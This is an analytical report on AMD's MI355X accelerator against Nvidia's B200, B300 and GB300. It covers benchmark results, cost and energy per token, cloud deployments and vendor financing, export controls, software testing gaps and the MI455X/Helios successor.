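At the launch, AMD claimed that the MI355X was up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's competing chips in inference and up to 1.13 times as fast in training. AMD later commissioned the research firm Signal65 to compare eight-GPU MI355X and B200 servers. *AMD Instinct MI355X GPU platform vs NVIDIA HGX B200 GPU platform* (Lewis, Fellows and Moccari, 2026) reports that the MI355X had 1.3 times the B200's throughput on GPT-OSS-120B and 1.27 times on Qwen3-Next-80B. On the much larger Kimi-K2.6, it had 0.86 times the B200's throughput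 overall but was ahead when many requests ran at once.

The largest claims in Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026) are about cost, including that the MI355X produces up to 2.15 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200. They rely on rental prices of $4.71 per hour for an MI355X and $7.80 for a B200, the average on-demand prices at several cloud providers on 10 July 2026. At equal speed, the price difference alone would give the MI355X 1.66 times as many tokens per dollar, so it contributes more to the 2.15 figure than the chip's speed does. The paper also claims that an MI355X server can run a chat application for the same number of users at 39.6% lower cost, which is simply the price difference. Large buyers negotiate discounts, so their price ratio could be quite different.

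An earlier Signal65 analysis favoured Nvidia by a far wider margin. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 Racks Deliver a 28x Performance Uplift Over AMD MI355X* reports its main result, that a GPU in a GB200 NVL72 had 28 times the throughput of an MI355X at 75 tokens per second per user. The data came from InferenceMAX (now InferenceX), an open benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The 28-fold figure is a poor estimate of the difference between the chips. A system near its maximum speed per user can serve only a few users, so a faster system's throughput advantage at that speed becomes very large. InferenceX had also not yet tested MI355Xs working together across servers, so the analysis compared a rack with well-developed software to separate AMD servers.

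### MLPerf

MLPerf is a set of standard tests from the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies run the tests on their own systems under common rules and choose which ones to enter. In the September 2025 inference round, AMD entered a pruned version of Llama 3.1 405B, so the MI355X's 27% lead over the GB200 on that model, reported in Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown*, is probably not a like-for-like result.

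The April 2026 MLPerf round gives a fairer comparison with Nvidia's eight-GPU servers, on Llama 2 70B. AMD's figures, republished in Digital Terminal's *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves Over 1M Tokens/Sec in MLPerf 6.0 AI Benchmark*, show the MI355X matching the B200's speed when all requests were available at the start, reaching 97% of it when requests arrived over time, and 119% under a stricter response-time limit. The corresponding figures against the B300 were 92%, 93% and 104%, according to StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves MLPerf Inference v6.0 Gains*. Llama 2 70B is a 2023 model that fits on one GPU, so these results are weak evidence of performance on models that depend on the links between GPUs. AMD did not enter the test with DeepSeek-R1, a large mixture-of-experts model, as taekim noted in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*.

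AMD entered DeepSeek-R1 in the next round, in September 2026. It and the cloud company Crusoe submitted a cluster of 512 MI355Xs, which was the largest system of the round according to Rißka's *MLPerf Inference v6.1*. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that this cluster had the highest total throughput on DeepSeek-R1. The total does not show which chip was faster, because AMD's cluster had about 1.8 times as many GPUs as Nvidia's Blackwell entries, which used 288. The GB300 was ahead on GPT-OSS-120B, and AMD's system beat the GB200 on Llama 2 70B.

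In June 2026, AMD reported that the MI355X came within 5% and 6% of the B200 on two language-model training tests. The investor site What The Chip Happened reported that the MI355X took 8.27 minutes to fine-tune Llama 2 70B on eight GPUs, compared with 5.6 minutes for the GB300. Nvidia also submitted runs on up to 8,192 GPUs. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026) shows that AMD's first multi-server training entries used the older MI300X and MI325X, with at most 512 GPUs. MLPerf therefore offers little evidence on how well the MI355X trains models across many servers. By the November 2026 round, Nvidia was promoting its next-generation Vera Rubin racks as up to twice as fast as the GB300 generation (NVIDIA, 2026).

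### Where combined methods failed

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX itself and publishes the code and data. The benchmark is more independent than the vendors' own tests, although Nvidia and AMD both supply hardware and help tune the software. Most tests use vLLM, SGLang (a similar open-source program), or a vendor's own engine, which is ATOM for AMD and TensorRT-LLM for Nvidia.

Many of the February 2026 tests ran prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs. When one group does both, each new prompt interrupts the answers in progress. Separate groups avoid this, and operators can tune each for its own phase, but the KV cache has to move from the prefill group to the decode group. Patel and colleagues found that the MI355X roughly matched the B200 in this setup when both ran SGLang in FP8. It was slightly ahead at medium speeds and slightly behind at low and high speeds. The B200 did better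 with TensorRT-LLM.

The MI355X fell well behind when the same split was combined with FP4. Even with multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens and checks them together, it only just beat a B200 that wasn't using the technique. At higher speeds per user, the split setup was slower than a single server doing both phases, even though splitting the work should have helped the MI355X.

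Patel and colleagues blamed kernels and communication software that AMD had not tuned for these combinations. A kernel tuned for one method may be slow or fail when another is added, because each method changes the data that the software must handle. FP4 packs the numbers differently and adds scale factors, expert parallelism gives each GPU batches of irregular size, and separate prefill and decode groups need a compatible KV cache layout.

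Quilici and colleagues describe such a failure with MiniMax M3, which has four key-value heads. The prefill group had four GPUs with one head each. The decode group had eight, also with one head each, because it stored every head twice. The software required the two groups' cache blocks to differ in size by a factor of two, so it rejected the connection. The decode GPUs never received the cache, and the model scored zero on a school mathematics test until programmers corrected the check.

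Single-server performance improved quickly after February. On 1 March the MI355X was about ten times slower than the B200 on Kimi K2.5, but 25 days later it was close, mainly because of a fix to how vLLM chose attention kernels, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference*. On GLM-5, the MI355X became up to 40% cheaper per token than the B200 in FP8 with SGLang, though SemiAnalysis notes that this took AMD 14 weeks from the model's release. Early results on a new model thus reflect AMD's software more than its chip, but operators who need to serve the model in its first weeks are still limited by that software.

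### Replayed coding sessions

In August 2026, SemiAnalysis added a test called AgentX, which imitates the traffic from AI coding agents. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at each turn, so its requests are long and mostly repeat earlier ones. Quilici and colleagues recorded their firm's use of coding agents and selected 393 sessions. The median request had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens.

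To protect privacy, the sessions contain synthetic code instead of the original text, but they keep the original pattern of repeated passages, the pauses between requests and the launches of helper agents. After a warm-up that fills the caches, each test replays many sessions at once for an hour. Synthetic text would distort multi-token prediction, so the test uses measurements on real coding data to set the share of drafted tokens that the model accepts.

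A server that still holds the KV cache of earlier turns does not have to process them again, so memory capacity matters a great deal here. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a B300 server could hold the cache for about 43 million tokens and a B200 server for 22 million. With 384 sessions running, 91% of the B300 server's input was already cached in GPU memory, compared with 73% for the B200 server with 196 sessions. The MI355X's 288 GB should bring a similar benefit, but AMD's software made poor use of the next level of storage, the host computer's main memory. Until version 7.14, ROCm lacked a function for copying many pieces of cache in one batch.

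Until 21 August, the MI355X with SGLang matched the B200 with vLLM on performance per dollar when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, measured by the total time to answer a request. Then Nvidia and Inferact, a company that develops vLLM, released improvements that put the B200 ahead. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* also reports that the B200 with SGLang and the B300 with vLLM had been ahead all along. The MI355X did best with few users per server, where tensor parallelism is enough. It fell behind at high throughput, where expert parallelism matters more.

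The differences were much larger on some other models. On GLM 5.3 with SGLang, Nvidia's cost per token was up to five times lower at 150 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* calculates that Nvidia would still be cheaper at that speed even if AMD's chips were free, because hosting and powering them would cost more per token than Nvidia's whole system. On Qwen3.5, Nvidia was more than 20 times better at 90 tokens per second.

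ATOM reversed some of these results. On Kimi K3, the MI355X with ATOM had better performance per dollar than even the GB300 NVL72 with vLLM, for requests that took 40 to 60 seconds in total. On GLM 5.3, it beat the GB300 NVL72 over part of the range, with either SGLang or TensorRT-LLM on the Nvidia side. The GLM result uses an experimental measure of speed:

$$\text{speed} = \frac{\text{output tokens}}{\text{wait for first token} + \text{time to produce the output}}$$

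A long wait before the first token greatly lowers this measure. Generating a 444-token answer at 150 tokens per second takes about 3 seconds, so a 3-second wait before the first token cuts the measured speed to about 75 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis advises buyers to check the wait and the output speed separately before relying on the result.

Nvidia's software also had trouble with new combinations of techniques. Kimi K3 has to be spread over more than one B200 server, and vLLM initially could not combine one method of spreading it with drafting several tokens at once. The B200 was far behind the MI355X until developers fixed this.

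### Does ATOM count?

Quilici and colleagues object that hardly any customers run ATOM. They say most AI labs reject it because it lacks many features, and they know of only one production user, a small advertising unit at Alibaba. Companies that run vLLM or SGLang do not get ATOM's speed until AMD adds the same improvements to those programs. By contrast, several large hosting companies use Nvidia's own engine, TensorRT-LLM.

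ATOM was also designed for single questions and answers, and AMD had to adapt it for long sessions. On one AgentX trace with DeepSeek V4, it initially reused only 5.6% of the repeated input because it discarded short-lived data needed to resume from the cache. Changing what it kept raised this to 96%. ATOM's results are good evidence of what the MI355X can do, but they apply directly only to customers willing to run ATOM.

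AMD argues that buyers should look beyond a single measure. In its statement on the April MLPerf results, it said that customers want good single-server speed, efficient scaling, quick support for new models and reproducible results. The Signal65 paper likewise translates its results into tasks such as analysing financial documents. In the August results, the ranking changed with the model, the engine and the required speed, so buyers have reason to test on their own workloads. Those results don't favour AMD in general, since the MI355X was uncompetitive for long coding sessions on Qwen3.5 with SGLang.

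### Cost and energy per token

SemiAnalysis' public dashboard combines hourly cost and speed in a comparison using GLM 5.3 in FP4 on AgentX. Its cost estimates use July 2026 prices. The energy figures below come from dividing power by the dashboard's throughput per megawatt.

| Tokens per second per user | System | Tokens per second per GPU | Cost per million tokens | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
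| 130 | GB300 NVL72 | 17,187 | $0.037 | 0.12 J |
| 130 | MI355X | 9,599 | $0.043 | 0.22 J |
| 177 | GB300 NVL72 | 9,535 | $0.067 | 0.22 J |
| 177 | MI355X | 5,720 | $0.073 | 0.37 J |
| 224 | GB300 NVL72 | 5,558 | $0.115 | 0.38 J |
| 224 | MI355X | 4,325 | $0.096 | 0.48 J |

These token counts evidently include input, most of which comes from the cache, so the costs per token are far lower than for generating new text. The figures imply that each GB300 costs about $2.30 an hour and each MI355X about $1.50. The GB300 is therefore cheaper per token only if it processes more than about 1.5 times as many tokens per hour. It processes 1.8 times as many at the lowest speed in the table, but only 1.3 times as many at the highest, where the MI355X is 16% cheaper. SemiAnalysis cautions that costs are not strictly comparable when only one of the systems splits prefill and decode.

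The dashboard changes as the software changes. Another version, SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Chip Comparison*, compares the MI355X with the older GB200 NVL72 on the same model. It shows the Nvidia rack as 23% to 65% cheaper, with the largest gap at 198 tokens per second.

The MI355X used 27% to 77% more energy per token than the GB300 at the three speeds in the table. The dashboard's figures imply about 2.1 kW of data-centre power for each GPU in either system, so the faster chip uses proportionally less energy per token. In February, Patel and colleagues also found Nvidia's chips more energy-efficient in every workload they tested. For an operator limited by its power supply, this could outweigh the lower price of AMD's chips.

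## Who has installed these chips, and what has followed them?

The main known buyers of the MI355X are cloud companies, which rent it out by the hour. Their announcements mix chips in service with chips they only plan to install, so the table lists the two separately.

| Company | Chips announced | Cost | Site and promised date | Known to be running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Clusters of up to 131,072 | – | – | On general sale since October 2025 |
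| Crusoe | About 13,000 | About $400 million | One US site, autumn 2025 | On sale; installation in Ohio under way in February 2026 |
| Vultr | 24,000 | Over $1 billion | Springfield, Ohio, early 2026 | Earlier MI355X capacity; Springfield still unopened in January 2026 |
| HUMAIN | – | – | Saudi Arabia | Serving customers by September 2026 |

### Announced and running

When Oracle announced its MI355X service in June 2025, it said its network could join up to 131,072 GPUs in one cluster, but it did not say it had bought that many. The GPUs alone in a cluster of that size could draw about 184 MW. AMD and Oracle announced the service's general availability in October 2025. Oracle set the price at $8.60 per hour, evidently per GPU, which is nearly twice the $4.71 average that Signal65 found among cloud providers the following July.

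Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told Reuters in June 2025 that the company planned to buy roughly 13,000 chips (Cherney, 2025, *‘Neocloud’ Crusoe to buy $400 million worth of AMD chips*). At the reported total of $400 million, each chip would cost about $31,000. All of them were to go into one liquid-cooled building due to open that autumn. In February 2026, Babu reported for Reuters, citing The Information, that Crusoe was still installing AMD chips at an Ohio data centre that the Canadian developer 5C was building. Crusoe's product page, *AMD Instinct MI355X GPU*, lists the chip as available now. In September 2026, Crusoe and AMD entered a working 512-GPU cluster in MLPerf, equal to about 4% of the planned purchase.

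The largest single order with a named site is Vultr's 50 MW cluster of 24,000 MI355Xs in Springfield, announced in December 2025. Vultr was already renting out other MI355Xs. The cluster's power supply is 2.1 kW per GPU, which matches the data-centre power in SemiAnalysis' cost comparisons. The local radio station WYSO reported in *New $1.3B Springfield data center expected to open in early 2026* (2025) that 5C owns the building and leases it to Vultr. The two companies expected to invest up to $1.3 billion and create 120 jobs, and received tax relief worth about $127 million. A month later, WYSO's *Springfield data center developer details plans for reduced water use, energy commitments* (2026) still put the opening "in the coming months".

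The clearest report of a working installation outside the United States comes from Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, runs MI355Xs there in a joint venture with AMD and the network equipment maker Cisco. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that customers are renting the GPUs for training and inference. The article relies on HUMAIN's press release and does not give the number of chips. The venture's next 250 MW, due in the second half of 2027, will use the MI400 series instead.

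*Rackspace, AMD to deploy 30 MW AI cloud for enterprises* (Salivio, 2026) describes an agreement to install AMD systems in Rackspace's data centres between late 2026 and 2028. At 2.1 kW each, 30 MW would power about 14,000 MI355Xs, but on that timetable some of the capacity will probably go to newer chips.

### Demand that AMD helped to finance

AMD has a financial stake in some of this demand. Babu reports that AMD agreed to guarantee a $300 million loan from Goldman Sachs that Crusoe would use to buy and deploy AMD's chips. If Crusoe could not find customers, AMD would lease the chips back. The guarantee let Crusoe borrow at around 6%, much less than it would otherwise have paid.

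AMD has also invested in Vultr. Eastland's *AMD-backed Vultr to build US$1 bil chip cluster in Ohio for AI* reports that Vultr built the Springfield cluster without a customer, although its chief executive, J.J. Kardwell, expected to sell the capacity long before it opened. Vultr paid for part of the cluster by expanding a credit line.

Nvidia has made similar deals with young cloud companies. Such deals make a chip order weaker evidence of demand than a customer renting the chips. Crusoe's and Vultr's orders total about 37,000 chips, most of which have no publicly identified end user.

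### Who uses them, and who did not buy

The sellers promote the MI355X for training and inference. Oracle's *Accelerate Enterprise AI with AMD Instinct GPUs on OCI*, for example, recommends it for AI agents and high-throughput inference. Eastland names three users of Vultr's AMD services: the AI companies Clarifai and LiquidMetal AI, and the biotechnology firm MindWalk. These customers may be using older AMD chips, since Vultr rents several generations. The cloud companies' announcements name no notable model trained on the MI355X. The best-documented work on it is kernel development and testing by Zyphra, SemiAnalysis and AMD.

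Microsoft, one of the few customers large enough to buy whole data centres of chips, passed over the MI350 series. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), an analysis from SemiAnalysis, reports that Microsoft bought the MI300X but then skipped both the MI325X and the MI355X. It attributes this to unreliable Samsung memory in the MI300X and poor software. In July 2026 Microsoft ordered the MI455X, a deal also covered in *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters* (Prickett Morgan, 2026). Shan and colleagues expect OpenAI to be the main user of those systems.

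### Sales and export rules

AMD's data-centre business had record revenue of $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 97% more than a year earlier (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). That includes EPYC server processors, so sales of the MI350 series were far lower. Accelerators and server processors each set a revenue record, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (박, 2026, *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑*). AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had both more than doubled. If so, accelerator sales probably grew by less than 97%, or the total would have risen further. Most of the accelerators sold were probably MI350-series chips, because AMD planned to expand production of MI455X racks only in the fourth quarter.

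Export controls limit where AMD can sell the series. The US rates a chip by its total processing performance, which is its peak dense speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The number format with the highest score counts, which for the MI350 series is FP6 because it runs as fast as FP4 but has more bits. The MI355X scores about 10,070 × 6, or 60,000, and the MI350X about 55,000. The Commerce Department's October 2023 rule requires a licence to ship data-centre chips to China, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates if they score 4,800 or more, so the HUMAIN installation would have needed US approval.

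The department normally refused applications for China. In January 2026 it began to judge applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The MI350X and MI355X exceed both limits. The smaller MI350P card meets the bandwidth limit at 4,000 GB/s, but its score of about 27,600 is too high.

### Too few chips for testing

Nvidia leads the MI355X partly because of its software, and AMD's engineers need many MI355Xs to improve their own. Shan and colleagues write that the engineers' chief complaint is a lack of stable GPU clusters. AMD has enough single servers for development but far too few large clusters for work that spreads a model over several servers, where its software is weakest. Another 2,000 MI355Xs were due in July 2026, and 6,000 more chips, a mix of MI325Xs and MI355Xs, were due later in the year. Even then, AMD would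 have less than a tenth of the stable capacity that Nvidia's developers use.

Some of AMD's clusters are temporary. Shan and colleagues write that AMD relies too much on "backstopped" capacity, which it rents from cloud companies under guarantees like the one it gave Crusoe. These arrangements help cloud companies finance their purchases, but AMD's engineers may have to move off a cluster when a paying customer arrives.

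vLLM's developers use gating tests, which a code change has to pass before they can merge it. Unless some of these tests run on AMD hardware, a change that breaks AMD support can still pass. AMD wanted to have gating tests in place by its July event that covered at least 90% of what Nvidia's cover. It was progressing well until its managers moved clusters away from the vLLM team, and coverage immediately fell sharply.

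Missing tests matter because some bugs appear only in particular combinations of settings. With SGLang and expert parallelism, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 80% on a school mathematics test when the decode servers handled 64 requests at once, compared with about 94% at every other load, so an operator who tested only at 32 and 128 requests would have missed the error. An earlier form of the bug made the model write fluent but wrong answers and score zero. AMD fixed that version in June 2026 but declined to prioritize the remaining error.

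AI coding agents can now write much of the missing software. One rewrite by AMD's agent, GEAK, made a model run about 22% faster on the MI355X. But each agent needs GPUs to test its code, and an engineer may run dozens of agents at once, so the shortage of test hardware matters more as code becomes easier to write.

These accounts of AMD's internal problems come mostly from unnamed engineers. SemiAnalysis knows the software in detail because it uses the MI355X daily and reports more bugs than anyone else. In the same article, it gives AMD "a great chance of success" if the company solves its cluster and production problems, so it is far from hostile to AMD.

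### The MI455X and the Helios rack

AMD's next accelerator, the MI455X, removes the MI355X's main hardware limitation, its eight-GPU scale-up domain. AMD sells the MI455X in a rack called Helios, which joins 72 GPUs. Shan and colleagues provide the figures for the MI455X.

| | MI355X | MI455X |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FP8 speed, dense | 5.0 petaFLOP/s | 20 petaFLOP/s |
| Memory | 288 GB HBM3E | 432 GB HBM4 |
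| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s |
| GPUs in scale-up domain | 8 | 72 |
| Scale-up bandwidth per GPU, each direction | 0.54 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| L2 cache | 8 × 4 MB | 2 × 96 MB |
| Local memory per compute unit | 160 KB | 320 KB |

In a Helios rack, each GPU connects to twelve switch chips from Broadcom, and every switch connects to all 72 GPUs. A GPU has six lanes to each switch, and each lane carries 200 gigabits per second:

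$$12 \times 6 \times 200 / 8 = 1{,}800 \text{ GB/s in each direction}$$

A Helios GPU can send all of this to a single neighbour, whereas the direct link between two MI355Xs carries 76.8 GB/s. The difference is even larger beyond eight GPUs. Oracle's MI355X servers have 3,200 gigabits per second of cluster networking, or 50 GB/s per GPU, so a GPU in Helios can exchange data with 71 others 36 times as fast as an MI355X can with a GPU in another server.

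The larger domain also speeds up decode. Eight MI355Xs take 13 milliseconds to read the weights of the 1.6-trillion-weight model described earlier, while each MI455X in a Helios rack can read its share in about half a millisecond. Communication and the KV cache add to both times, so the real gain would be smaller.

Shan and colleagues expect production of the Helios rack to grow slowly. It depends on many internal cables, which are tedious to fit and can fail. Up to 85% of the copper wiring between GPUs and switches also needs chips called retimers to restore the signal, because AMD's signalling circuits are too weak. Each rack needs more than 550 retimers, which technicians have to tune during assembly. Nvidia had similar trouble with cables in its GB200 and GB300 racks and removed them from the next design.

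The large orders nevertheless go to this generation. Anthropic has announced that it will deploy 2 GW of AMD chips, 40 times the power of Vultr's Springfield cluster. Under their agreements with AMD, OpenAI and Meta receive AMD shares as they buy more computing power and the share price rises. Shan and colleagues calculate that at the highest price target, $600, the shares would be worth about 105% of what the two companies pay for the hardware. Such orders are weak evidence of what other buyers would pay for the same racks.

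Most of Meta's order is for a smaller version with half the compute dies and half the memory stacks, each stack shorter. Its memory capacity works out to 144 GB, a third of the full chip's. According to Shan and colleagues, Meta's recommendation-system engineers chose it for their own work, and the company's language-model laboratory has no interest in it.

Few other customers will have the new chips soon. Vultr is taking orders for MI455Xs due in the fourth quarter of 2026, with installations planned across 2027 and 2028 (Mitchell, 2026, *Vultr adds AMD MI455X GPU & Helios rackscale support*). So for at least part of 2027, the MI355X will probably remain the newest AMD accelerator that many customers can rent.

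### Two instruction sets to support

The MI455X uses a different instruction set (gfx1250 in AMD's software tools) from the MI355X (gfx950). It runs threads in groups of 32 rather than 64. It also has a new unit, much like one in Nvidia's chips, that copies blocks of data from HBM straight to local memory. Two large L2 caches replace the MI355X's eight small ones and its Infinity Cache, which should reduce the duplicate reads that AMD tried to avoid in its Fleet study.

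Kernels tuned for the MI355X will therefore need rewriting, especially assembly code such as Zyphra's attention kernels, whose speed depends on the exact order and timing of instructions. Higher-level software carries over more easily. For example, AMD's program for moving the KV cache between servers runs mostly on the host processor and should work with either chip. Nvidia has less to rewrite because its Rubin chips use an instruction set very similar to Blackwell's.

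AMD now has to write and test kernels for both the MI355X and the MI455X with the same scarce engineers and clusters. In July 2026 the MI355X still had better support. SGLang's nightly tests covered it on two-server setups, whereas SGLang's package for the MI455X had no tests. Support for the MI455X in PyTorch, the most widely used framework for AI models, was not yet active in any released version. But since the spring, developers had proposed well over a hundred changes for the MI455X in two of AMD's kernel libraries. The MI455X's large customers give AMD a strong reason to shift more effort to it.

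A difference in number formats could also put the MI355X at a disadvantage. Nvidia's four-bit format, NVFP4, is more accurate than MXFP4 because it gives each block of 16 numbers its own eight-bit floating-point scale, while MXFP4 has larger blocks and coarser scales. Shan and colleagues write that NVFP4 is quickly becoming the default for four-bit models. Unlike the MI455X, the MI355X cannot calculate with NVFP4 directly, so its users have to convert such models to another format, and converting them to MXFP4 may reduce their accuracy somewhat.

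Kardwell told Bloomberg that six years is a conservative estimate of a GPU's useful life, so an MI355X installed in 2026 would stay in service until about 2032. Over that time, its owner will depend on AMD or open-source developers to write gfx950 kernels for each important new model. Large cloud companies could do some of this work themselves because much of AMD's compiler and kernel code is open, but a small company renting a few servers could not easily do so.
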